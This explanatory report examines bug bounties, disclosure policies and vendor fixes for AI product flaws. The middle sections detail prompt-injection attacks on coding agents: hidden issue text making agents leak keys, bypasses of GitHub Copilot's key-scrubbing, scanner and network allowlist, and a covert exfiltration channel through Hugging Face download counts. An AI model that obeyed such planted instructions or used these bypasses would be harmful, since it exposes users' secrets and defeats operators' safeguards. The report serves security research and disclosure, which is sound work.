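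Bounties can draw attention away from less serious flaws. After Google raised its rewards, the share of bugs in Tier 2, its ordinary applications, fell by about half. The figures Wang and colleagues report imply that the number of Tier 2 bugs fell from about ten a month to about seven. They suggest that researchers may have shifted their effort towards better-paid targets. Google might welcome that, because medium-value bugs take time to review. The trade-off is less clear for AI products, because a minor flaw, such as the gap in Copilot's link filter, may become part of an exploit chain.

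Some harms are also difficult to demonstrate. A blog post can convincingly show a stolen document, but a summary slightly distorted by a planted instruction may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary model mistake. A firm that sells agent monitoring has little reason to publish an attack its own monitor would miss, though its rivals might.

Vendors can fill some of these gaps by paying for a test in advance, because the tester then earns the fee whether or not they find a flaw. The evaluation of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs recorded 720 failed attempts, which a bounty hunter would have had little reason to write up. But a vendor that pays for a test can decide which products to include, and often whether anyone else sees the results.

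## Which reports AI vendors accept and reward

Each vendor decides which kinds of flaws qualify for a bounty. The large AI vendors generally accept reports of prompt injection that harms another user, and refuse reports that only show a model writing something it shouldn't. The rules for cases between these vary a lot, and most vendors have no rules about AI flaws.

### What vendors' policies cover

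The broadest evidence comes from a University of Edinburgh study by Piao and colleagues, which covered 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists that Gartner, a market research company, keeps for nine AI-related categories. For each vendor, they searched bounty platforms, the web and the "security.txt" files in which many websites explain how to report flaws. Their data run to August 2025.

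Of the vendors studied, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy but paid nothing, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no reporting channel. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their rules.

Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text from those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by topic. Two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The team also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes since 2018. In the earliest, Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Changes were rare until 2023, and at least 20 companies made them in 2024.

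One early date looks wrong. The study lists Asana, which makes project management software, as accepting reports of "prompt injection" in 2020, and gives the month as March in one passage and June in another. Willison coined the term in 2022, so Asana probably added it later.

The table shows how often the policies listed some common types of flaw as in scope (the vendor accepts reports of them) or out of scope.

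| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model ("extraction") | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

(The paper's percentages for harmful output and hallucination differ between passages, so the counts are safer.)

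Vendors agree more about flaws they define by the harm, such as a stranger reading private data, than about flaws they define by the technique. The same attack can fit both descriptions. A researcher who reports the hostile email from the earlier example as "prompt injection" may find it excluded, although no policy in the study excluded unauthorised access to data.

The numbers are small, and most policies that mention AI flaws don't mention prompt injection. The policies describe what vendors say they will accept, but staff may be stricter or more generous in practice.

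Only 5% of vendors accepted reports of discrimination, toxicity or misinformation, although these problems made up 41% of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with the vendors' policies. However, the incident database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overrepresents embarrassing answers and underrepresents data leaks.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

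Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The "proactive" profile covers the 46 vendors that explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, welcome such reports and usually give definitions or examples. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to an existing list with little explanation. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI reports to a separate form or address and offered no reward for them.

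The largest group, with 115 vendors, was "silent", meaning that they accepted reports of flaws but didn't mention AI. A silent vendor might still act on a report about AI. Cursor, for example, was in this group and had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Of the silent vendors, 49 used bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which had added AI categories to their forms. Researchers could report an AI flaw to a silent vendor but couldn't know beforehand whether it would accept the report.

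The remaining 103 vendors are "restrictive", a label that suits few of them. Only seven explicitly refused AI reports, and one of those, the bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary. The other 96 had no channel for any kind of flaw. A start-up that hasn't set up a security address may not have considered AI reports at all. (The profiles also imply that 53 vendors mention AI, slightly more than the 48 behind the 18% figure.)

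Vendors that pay for AI flaws mostly reward them at the same rates as conventional flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Of these, 20 used the same prices as for conventional flaws of equal severity, nine generally paid more and four paid less. No vendor offered more for an AI flaw than it did for the most serious conventional flaws.

### Reasons for refusing a report

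In their policies, eight vendors exclude AI findings with no demonstrated impact, seven exclude expected behaviour, five exclude results that a reviewer can't reproduce, and two exclude problems they can't patch. Each exclusion is sensible for some reports but would also rule out some that matter.

**Expected behaviour.** Skyscanner, a travel search company, excludes some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". This is reasonable if a user asks a chatbot for a rude poem and gets one. But in the hostile email example, a stranger ended up with a confidential document even though the assistant is supposed to read mail, search documents that its user may see and display pictures. A reviewer who checked each step separately would find only expected behaviour. It makes more sense to ask whether the user or her employer authorised the result.

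A vendor that rejects reports with no demonstrated impact will miss some early warnings. Suppose Aim Labs had stopped halfway through its work on EchoLeak and reported only that Copilot's filter missed images with labelled addresses. The browser still blocked those images, so no data could leak, and such a vendor could fairly have refused the report. Yet fixing the filter then would have removed a link that the finished attack chain needed. Still, reviewers can't pay for every oddity that might help an attacker.

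An attack that doesn't work every time can still be a threat. If it works one time in five, an attacker who can send ten emails has an 89% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. But reviewers have a practical reason to want more reliable attacks, because they need to check the repair. If an attack works one time in 20, then 20 attempts would all fail about 36% of the time even if the repair had done nothing.

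OpenAI argued that problems in a model are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", but Google accepts the reports and asks for protections around the feature. OpenAI's argument is strong for a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions but weak for a data leak. OpenAI stopped ShadowLeak by restricting which web addresses ChatGPT could open, which didn't require making the model harder to deceive.

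Another reason GitHub gives is that it accepts some low risks to make its product more usable. Outsiders can dispute that judgement, but researchers at least learn that the company knows about the risk.

### Current rules at four vendors

OpenAI has changed its position since the Edinburgh study. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports of prompt injection by a third party if the attack makes a victim's agent leak data or take a harmful action at least half the time. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope, but OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular harms, such as biological risks. The announcement doesn't give a maximum reward. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a news summary, puts it at $7,500.

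The 50% threshold is clearer than a general demand for consistency, but a small number of tests can give the wrong answer about whether an attack meets it. If an attack works 60% of the time and a reviewer tries it ten times, there is about a 17% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how many attempts it makes. Researchers who send records of their own repeated tests should have a better case.

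Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports through its abuse programme. The new rules apply when interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the flaw. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes the most serious category as attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact".

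Google pays up to $20,000 for such an attack on a flagship product, like Search or Gemini, and bonuses for a good or novel report can raise that to $30,000. SecurityWeek reports a base maximum of $15,000 for stealing sensitive data from flagship and standard products, and $10,000 for other products. Google's older criteria, reproduced in Dark Reading's *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*, made a similar distinction, accepting hidden prompt injections that changed a victim's account and excluding jailbreaks in the user's own session.

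Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, as revised in April 2026, offers $250 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. It excludes prompt injection that affects only the attacker and attempts to extract Copilot's hidden instructions. Microsoft rates prompt injection as critical if it can steal another user's data without any action by that user, as EchoLeak could.

Microsoft's rewards for critical flaws depend on the type of flaw and the quality of the report. The consumer programme pays up to $30,000 for a critical code injection flaw, but only up to $8,000 for a critical prompt injection, which Microsoft classes as "inference manipulation". If a prompt injection also qualifies as information disclosure, the maximum is $12,000, because Microsoft pays the highest single award that applies. It can pay more at its discretion. A poor report of a critical inference manipulation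 flaw earns $2,000.

The bounty rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product that Aim Labs attacked, have been narrower. Microsoft limited the product's 2026 bounty to participants in a live hacking event, who could submit reports from 17 February to 18 March. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft has extended its bounties to all its products, so reports submitted at other times may still earn a reward.

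Anthropic's unpaid disclosure policy covered conventional website flaws and excluded adversarial testing of models, though the company invited reports of jailbreaks by email. In May 2026, Anthropic closed that programme to new reports and directed researchers to a bug bounty. Through a separate bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic seeks "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably get forbidden answers from a model whatever the question and also defeat the company's safety classifiers. In an earlier round, it offered up to $15,000 for a new one.

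A researcher who traces a problem in Copilot to the underlying OpenAI model might find that neither Microsoft's programme nor OpenAI's clearly covers it. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but OpenAI's new bounty concerns OpenAI's own products. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward reports of flaws in that model or tell researchers which models they use and where to report the flaws.

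### Why a complete chain pays best

These rules give researchers a reason to keep working until they can show harm to another person. A weakness that earns nothing alone can earn thousands of dollars as part of an attack. Microsoft's Copilot bounty, for example, excludes web addresses that redirect visitors to another site, unless the researcher combines the redirect with another flaw for a more serious effect.

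Under such rules, the bounty for the last step in EchoLeak would depend on how the flaw is classified. If the Teams address was an open redirect, as Willison called it, it would earn nothing on its own. If a Microsoft server made the outside request, as in Ravia's account, the flaw is closer to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests for them. The Copilot bounty pays up to $20,000 for a critical flaw of that type, though a report about Teams alone might come under different rules.

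A complete chain also helps the vendor's staff see the harm without imagining the missing steps, and then decide which link to repair. But a researcher who has found one weak link may keep it private while looking for the rest, leaving the vendor unaware of a flaw that an attacker could also find. The researcher risks losing the reward by waiting, because Microsoft typically doesn't pay for a flaw that someone else has already reported.

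It is unclear how often researchers hold findings back. Google's figures suggest that larger bounties attract reports of more serious flaws. If so, larger bounties may also tempt researchers to delay reporting until they have a complete chain.

Researchers also have to demonstrate visible harm without breaking rules against causing any. Under Anthropic's old policy, researchers were to exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove it, and to avoid other people's data. They can do this by creating one account for the attacker and another for the victim, then stealing a harmless secret from the victim's account. This is easy with a free chatbot, but testing Microsoft 365 Copilot requires a work or school account, and a realistic test also requires mail, documents and Teams.

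### Legal risk and safe harbour

Security testing without a vendor's permission can break computer crime laws or the product's terms of service. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets warn that many AI providers' terms prohibit reverse engineering and automatic data collection. A strict reading of such terms would prohibit Aim's work on Copilot, and perhaps the repeated automated runs researchers use to measure an attack's success rate.

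A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against research done within its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, and in 18% of the others. By those figures, about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five, made such a promise. Companies with more developed policies were more likely to include nearly every element the study looked for, so the difference doesn't show that writing about AI led vendors to protect researchers.

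Policies rarely explain the legal limits clearly. Of those that didn't mention AI, only 9% named a specific law, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Others told researchers to obey all applicable laws, which does little to help them work out whether a test is legal.

The wording of a safe harbour can also leave researchers unsure whether it covers them. Anthropic's old policy protected good-faith research that followed its rules, but Anthropic alone decided what qualified. Because it excluded adversarial testing of models, a researcher attempting prompt injection couldn't be sure of protection. HackerOne's record of the programme lists the platform's "gold standard" safe harbour, but the field for a separate AI safe harbour is empty.

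A vendor's promise also doesn't bind anyone else. Radware's attacks on ChatGPT used a connected Gmail account, and OpenAI couldn't have given permission on Google's behalf. OpenAI's new bounty requires researchers who test connectors using the Model Context Protocol to obey any third party's terms. Testing an agent that connects to ten services could therefore involve ten sets of terms, even if the agent's vendor welcomes the research.

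### Reporting one flaw to several vendors

Longpre and colleagues proposed a common system for outside reports in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Two co-authors, Cohen and Sherrets, describe three parts: a standard report format, legal protection with clear rules for testing, and a central hub to collect flaws and share them with the companies affected. Both work for HackerOne, which runs bounty and disclosure programmes and so has a commercial interest in the idea. Still, the same weaknesses recurred across Johann Rehberger's August 2025 reports, which gives some support for sharing.

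Before building the working reporting tool described in *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or which one applied to a particular flaw. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields.

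A short report form is easier for the researcher to fill in, but it may leave out details the vendor needs. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and is available through Anthropic's website, directly to programmers, and inside other companies' products. To repair a flaw, the developer needs to know which version the researcher used and how they reached it. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

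FLARE-AI first asks a few questions about the type of flaw, then chooses further questions based on the answers. Only six fields are required. It then produces a machine-readable report, which researchers can send to several developers and coordinating bodies at once or download and distribute themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that helped develop it.

Sharing reports more widely could save work for someone who, like Rehberger, finds flaws in many vendors' products. Vendors could still apply different rules about what counts as a flaw, and one may pay for an attack that another calls expected behaviour. Wider sharing could also expose an unfixed flaw to more people, so the researcher has to choose the recipients carefully.

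### Whether a researcher's reputation matters

Reviewers may judge similar reports differently depending on who sends them. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied 9,942 public reports on HackerOne, including 1,400 that vendors had rejected. The reports covered software in general, so the results may not apply to AI products.

The study used a language model to find reports with very similar text about the same type of weakness, then kept the 259 pairs in which reviewers had reached different decisions. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of pairs, and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 25%. The two reporters had equal reputation scores in the rest. Excluding those ties, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better result in 70% of pairs, compared with an expected 50% if reputation had no connection with the outcome.

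Part of that gap may come from how HackerOne calculates reputation. A reporter gains seven points when a vendor accepts and fixes a flaw, and loses five or ten for some kinds of rejected report. A successful report therefore raises the score that is supposed to explain its success. The effect of one report is small for an experienced researcher but could matter for a newcomer with few points.

Reports with similar text can also describe flaws of different severity. In one pair, both researchers reported clickjacking, in which an attacker's page tricks a visitor into clicking a hidden button on another site. Palo Alto Software accepted the report from a researcher with 8,342 reputation points, while Kubernetes, an open-source project, marked the one from a researcher with 44 points as only informative. The accepted report concerned a company's web application, whereas the Kubernetes reviewers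 said that a click on their site couldn't change anything sensitive. Reputation could still have influenced the decisions.

In another test, Zheng and colleagues trained a model to predict which reports vendors would reject. Among the reports it predicted would be rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from researchers with above-median reputations and 31% of those from other researchers. Reviewers may have given established researchers the benefit of the doubt, or those researchers may have supplied screenshots and videos that the model couldn't process. The evidence supports at most a modest advantage for people with a record of accepted reports.

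That advantage could grow as vendors receive more convincing but worthless reports written with AI. Anthropic's old policy allowed staff to close theoretical or false reports from scanners and AI tools, and required a working demonstration with each submission. Using AI to sort the reports has its own problems. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 on nearly 2,000 reports, it recognised only 28% of the invalid ones. A busy reviewer deciding which demonstrations to run first may well start with those from submitters they know.

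## What vendors fix, and what they tell the public

After accepting a report, a vendor decides how much of the product to change and how much to tell its customers. These decisions are easiest to compare when researchers report similar flaws to several vendors, as three teams did in work on coding agents that they published in 2026.

### How long repairs take

The table gives the dates of eight reports. Three concern Comment and Control, an attack pattern described below, and the last three come from Johann Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs.

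| Case | Product | Reported | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | September 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Comment and Control | Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| Comment and Control | Gemini CLI Action | October 2025 | Unknown (bounty in January 2026) | April 2026 |
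| Comment and Control | GitHub Copilot Agent | February 2026 | March 2026, perhaps only in part | April 2026 |
| Leak through DNS | Claude Code | May 2025 | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Editable settings file | GitHub Copilot | June 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Leak of a developer's secrets | Windsurf | May 2025 | No fix announced by publication | August 2025 |

The dates when Comment and Control was reported and fixed come from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a secondary summary. The other dates come from press coverage and the finders' accounts.

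Anthropic made the fastest repair in the table, closing the DNS leak in about two weeks. Windsurf's maker acknowledged Rehberger's report but did not answer his later questions about a fix, and he published after nearly three months.

A single fix date can understate how long a repair took. In January 2026, RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, told Anthropic that a stranger could take over some projects that used Claude Code on GitHub by opening one bug report. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic fixed the core flaw within four days and kept strengthening the software through the spring.

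### One attack on three coding agents

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, published an attack called Comment and Control on 15 April 2026, after working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name plays on "command and control", the security term for the channel an attacker uses to direct hijacked computers. In a post reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan explains that this attack uses GitHub as the channel.

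GitHub Actions is a service that runs automated jobs when something happens in a software project, such as someone opening an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Some projects use an AI agent for these jobs. The agent reads the issue or pull request, which almost anyone can write if the project is public. It can run commands and has access to the project's keys. It also posts its results where the public can read them, so an attacker doesn't need a server to receive the stolen keys. This setup meets all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

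The hostile email in the earlier example took effect only after the worker asked a question, but here the stranger usually starts the job by opening the issue or pull request.

Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking pull requests for security problems. It copied the pull request's title into the model's prompt unchanged and did not limit which tools the model could use. An attacker could put instructions in the title that made Claude run a command revealing the job's keys, and the tool would then publish the output as one of its security findings. The output also went into the job's log, where the attacker could collect it with less risk of being noticed.

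Guan then worked with the Johns Hopkins researchers to test Google's Gemini CLI Action, which works on issues. An issue's title, body and comments became part of the prompt, so an attacker could open an issue and add comments that reinforced the instructions in the title. Gemini posted its own access key in a public comment.

GitHub Copilot Agent was better protected, because GitHub had added three defences outside the model. The harness removed keys from the environment where the model's commands ran, scanned the agent's changes for keys before publishing them, and allowed network connections only to listed destinations. Guan got past all three. The first defence covered only the process that ran the command, while other processes on the same machine still held the keys. The scanner looked for the characters that GitHub's keys start with, so it missed keys that the agent had encoded. The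 list of destinations had to include GitHub, where the agent publishes its work.

The attacker hid instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display. Someone on the project still had to assign the issue to Copilot, but they would have seen only a harmless request.

Some projects that used these agents were not exposed, because GitHub by default withholds a project's keys from jobs started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the code. Some projects change that setting. Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of a single prompt injection pattern across three major vendors' agents. Rehberger had shown recurring patterns in more products eight months earlier, so the claim holds best for agents that run in GitHub Actions.

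### What the three vendors changed

Anthropic raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, but told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the command he had used, added security advice to the documentation and paid him $100. Guan objects that other commands reveal the same keys. His objection is plausible but untested. He did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

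Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google added "guardrail prompts" to Gemini's instructions but did not change which tools the agent could use. Extra instructions may make an attack fail more often, but the model receives them in the same input as the attacker's text.

GitHub first closed the report, saying it knew about the issue and could not reproduce the attack. Guan answered with code he had extracted from the product, which included a filter meant to keep keys away from the model's commands. The filter was good evidence that GitHub didn't consider exposing the keys acceptable. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but still called the problem a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions. BestHub records a fix on the same day, but GitHub's statement, as Guan quotes it, doesn't mention one.

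These responses did more to block the attack Guan had demonstrated than to remove its cause. Such attacks are possible because the agent reads strangers' text while holding valuable keys and more tools than its task requires.

Suppose an agent can run 40 commands, five of which can reveal a key. If the vendor blocks only the one in a researcher's report, the agent can still run the other four. If the vendor instead permits only the three commands the task requires, and none of those can reveal a key, it blocks all five without having to know which they are. Guan recommends permitting only what the task requires for tools, keys and network access. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes a March 2026 roadmap in which GitHub planned similar measures, with narrower access to keys and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

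The three bounties totalled $1,937, less than half the average that Google's main programme paid per flaw in late 2024. A severity score describes the harm if an attack succeeds, but a bounty may also depend on whether the vendor meant the product to withstand that attack. This may help explain the oddly low $100 that Anthropic paid for a flaw with a severity of 9.4.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three vendors had issued an advisory or assigned a CVE when Guan published. (Microsoft owns GitHub.) Anthropic had changed its tool 141 days earlier, according to BestHub's dates. Customers could have seen the change in the public code or the new documentation, but Anthropic did not notify those with an older version that they should replace it.

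Later CVEs for related products cover other flaws. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48540 · Github Actions · Anthropics/Claude-Code-Action* (2026) describes one from June, CVE-2026-47751, which involves a pull request containing a malicious settings file. Google published an advisory about Gemini CLI nine days after Guan's post, but it credits other researchers and doesn't describe his attack.

### Elad Meged's repeated reports

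Elad Meged of Novee Security, one of the researchers Google credited, had also been reporting flaws in Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code in GitHub Actions. After Anthropic patched each flaw and paid a bounty, Meged found another. He told Help Net Security that each patch shifted the boundary of what Anthropic considered safe, which "told us exactly where to look next".

A patch can help a researcher because it reveals the rule behind a defence. If a vendor removes one command from a list of safe commands, outsiders learn that the list exists and that the vendor has just reconsidered it. They can then check the commands still on the list, or what happens to a command's output after the harness approves the command.

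Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) lists three flaws in Claude Code, whose effects included running an attacker's code, reading any file and stealing keys. In the first attack that SC Media describes, instructions in an issue made Claude run code on the machine running the job. A later attack sent data out through Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

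Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face in advance for Claude Code's page-fetching tool, so Claude could open any file there without asking, including files that an attacker had uploaded. According to the official CVE record, Hugging Face counts each such request as a download. An attacker could make Claude encode a secret in its choice of which files to fetch, then work out the secret from the download counts. ZombieAgent also encoded information in which fixed addresses the agent opened.

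This appears to be the channel Meged reached in his final round, which he says made no connection to an attacker, wrote no data and left no logs. Anthropic closed it in version 2.1.163. The flaw is CVE-2026-54316, which the CVE record dates to 23 June 2026. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* mentions several patches for Claude Code but only that one CVE.

Meged said that Anthropic's fixes were not "inadequate or lazy". The company runs dozens of checks in that pipeline, and each patch fixed the flaw he had reported. He also said that the attacks became harder to detect with every round. Fewer people may be able to find the remaining attack routes, but customers are less likely to notice when someone uses one.

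### What paying for each bypass encourages

Meged thinks Anthropic was right to pay him and sees no bad faith. But he objects that a bounty pays for a single bug, so a vendor can keep paying bounties and still treat every bug as isolated. Each payment then makes the matter look closed, even though the same part of the design keeps failing.

His experience with Claude Code Action fits that description, but Google also pays for individual reports and responded to him with a broader fix. Its advisory of 24 April 2026, reproduced in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), describes two changes to the product's rules for what to trust.

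When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it used to trust the folder it was working in and load settings from it, even if a stranger had supplied them in a pull request. Customers now have to declare the folder trusted first. Gemini CLI also has a mode that skips requests for approval. In that mode, it used to ignore the detail in a customer's list of permitted commands, so permission for one harmless command allowed any command. It now enforces the list.

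Meged considers a fix structural if the software rechecks trust when it uses something, instead of relying on an earlier label. Google's changes come close to this. If a customer has limited the agent to one command, the software now enforces that limit when the agent acts, instead of only recording it in the settings file.

Such repairs can disrupt customers' work. Google warned that automated jobs would stop loading their settings until customers changed them, and that some jobs might fail silently. Blocking a single command, as Anthropic did after Guan's report, disrupts almost nobody. That difference probably explains vendors' preference for narrow patches better than bounty rules do.

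Paying for each bypass may still tempt researchers to hold back what they know about the underlying weakness. Someone who finds three routes through the same weakness could earn three bounties by reporting them one at a time, but perhaps only one by reporting the shared cause. There is no sign that Meged held anything back. A vendor could reduce the temptation by paying extra for reports that identify the cause, and by hiring the same researcher to try to break the fix before closing the case.

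### Reasons to fix a flaw quietly

Vendors have a reasonable case for saying little. When OpenAI blocked ZombieAgent on its own servers, ChatGPT's users had nothing to install. An advisory for every such fix would give security teams more to read and could cause them to miss the notices that require action.

But customers may want to know about a flaw even after the vendor has fixed it. An employer whose staff used the product before the repair might want to check for signs of a leak, replace exposed passwords or reconsider what it connects to the assistant. EchoLeak's CVE shows that a vendor can give public notice of a flaw in a hosted product.

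Vendors have documented some flaws as risks. If Anthropic warns that a tool can't withstand prompt injection, customers can decide to use it only on code from people they trust. That works for a private project with known contributors, but less well for a public one, where the point of a security review is often to examine code from strangers. Customers also can't learn from a general warning that a working attack exists, or which versions lack the defence against it.

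Publication can also help attackers, especially before most customers have updated, but attackers sometimes find a weakness before it is published. RyotaK (2026) notes in *Poisoning Claude Code* that attackers had exploited variants of the misconfigurations in his article before he published it. Publication might still have led more attackers to try.

The argument for secrecy is weakest for software that customers install. Meged used each patch as a guide to the next flaw, and a criminal could study the same patches. If the vendor publishes the code but not an advisory, customers who don't read code changes are the least likely to learn of the flaw. Outsiders can't study a fix to a hosted service this way, so secrecy offers more protection there.

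### Customers whom a quiet fix doesn't reach

Many development teams pin the tools they use to one version, so that a new version can't be installed until someone has reviewed it. Pinning is a sensible precaution against a supplier turning malicious, but it also blocks fixes. Teams normally update a pinned tool when they have a reason to, such as an advisory or CVE.

According to Google's advisory, customers of its GitHub tool get the newest Gemini CLI by default, but those who specified a version have to upgrade and check their settings. Anthropic's advisory on the Hugging Face flaw says that customers with automatic updates already have the fix, while those who update by hand need to install it.

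Other companies' products can contain old versions too. Red Hat, a business software company, includes Claude Code 2.1.138 in OpenShift Dev Spaces. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* confirms that this version has the flaw, offers no workaround, and lists the repair as "Fix deferred". The CVE led Red Hat to tell its customers that they were exposed, although it did not get the fix installed. Guan's findings had no CVE to prompt such a notice.

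A CVE identifier does not always give customers a clear idea of how dangerous a flaw is. CVE-2026-54316 has a severity score of 6.0 in its official record, a provisional 5.3 from Red Hat and 9.1 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The NVD's score is higher partly because the NVD assumes an attacker could alter data, although the official description mentions only theft. A security team that handles the highest scores first might treat this flaw as urgent or routine, depending on which database it uses.

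Notices can also arrive long after a fix. The identifier for the Gemini CLI flaw, CVE-2026-12537, appeared on 24 June 2026, about two months after Google published its advisory and the fix. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0, but describes only the attack through the settings folder and omits the ignored list of commands. The United Arab Emirates' Cyber Security Council issued its own warning, *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google Gemini CLI* (2026), five days after the identifier appeared.

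Customers may also have copied a vulnerable setup into their own projects. SC Media reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. When a vendor fixes its own project, those copies stay unchanged, and the vendor may not know who made them.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that researchers at AIR found a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The flaw, Plugin4Shell, was published in September 2026. For safety, customers of these agents could pin a plugin, an add-on from another developer, to a version that someone had reviewed. The agents requested that version but didn't check that they had received it, so an attacker who controlled the plugin could send other code to customers who had pinned it.

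Automatic updates in Claude Code and Codex repeated the faulty step in the background, so the substitution could reach plugins customers had already installed. GitHub blocks the trick that works against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, but some other code-hosting services allow it.

AIR reported the flaw to the vendors in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI released fixed versions of their agents. Microsoft had not fixed Copilot when Help Net Security published its article on 18 September, and Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Because people who still have Gemini CLI installed can't rely on an update, they need to hear about the flaw so they can stop using the program or remove its plugins.

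## What automated testing can do, and what it would still have to reproduce

AI vendors can change a hosted product at any time. Outsiders can't retest it by hand after every change, but a good enough automated tester could. Automated attack tools have already found serious flaws in dozens of AI products, including 63 applications that handle email. There is much less evidence that a tool can get a stolen document past several separate defences, as the EchoLeak team did by hand.

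### Turning the manual work into requirements

Three widely used free tools are garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo. Garak sends large sets of prompts and grades the replies. PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024, can also hold a conversation, with one model writing each new attempt in response to the last answer and another grading the result. Promptfoo, whose maker OpenAI agreed to buy, generates tests from a description of the product's purpose. A developer can connect any of these tools to a complete product, but has to build most of the test environment around it.

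The table lists what a tool would need to repeat the work of the researchers described in earlier sections. An oracle is the check a tester uses to decide whether an attempt broke a security rule.

| Requirement | What goes in | What comes out | What scanners provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full product with several accounts | Attacker and victim accounts, realistic mail and files | The state of each account after an attempt | A connection to the product |
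| A way to plant content | Emails, documents, web pages, bug reports | Confirmation that the product read them | Hostile text inside a prompt; PyRIT can also put it in a stored file |
| Marked secrets and an outside listener | A unique string in each private document | Every place where a string turns up | Mostly checks of the returned text |
| Memory across sessions | A planned order of conversations | What carried over from one to the next | Long conversations; Promptfoo also tests for planted memories |
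| Feedback at each step | One attempt | The defence that stopped it | The product's reply |
| An oracle | A security rule and a record of events | A verdict | Keyword lists, classifiers and model graders |
| Retesting after patches | A saved attack and the new version | Whether the attack or a variant still works | Repeat runs of saved tests |

Realistic data is harder to supply than accounts. In a test mailbox with ten messages, an assistant might retrieve the hostile email for almost any question, so a tool that used this mailbox would overrate the attack. A real mailbox has thousands of other emails that the assistant could retrieve instead. Pasting the email into a prompt is even less realistic because it skips the spam filter, the injection classifier and the search that determines whether the model receives the text.

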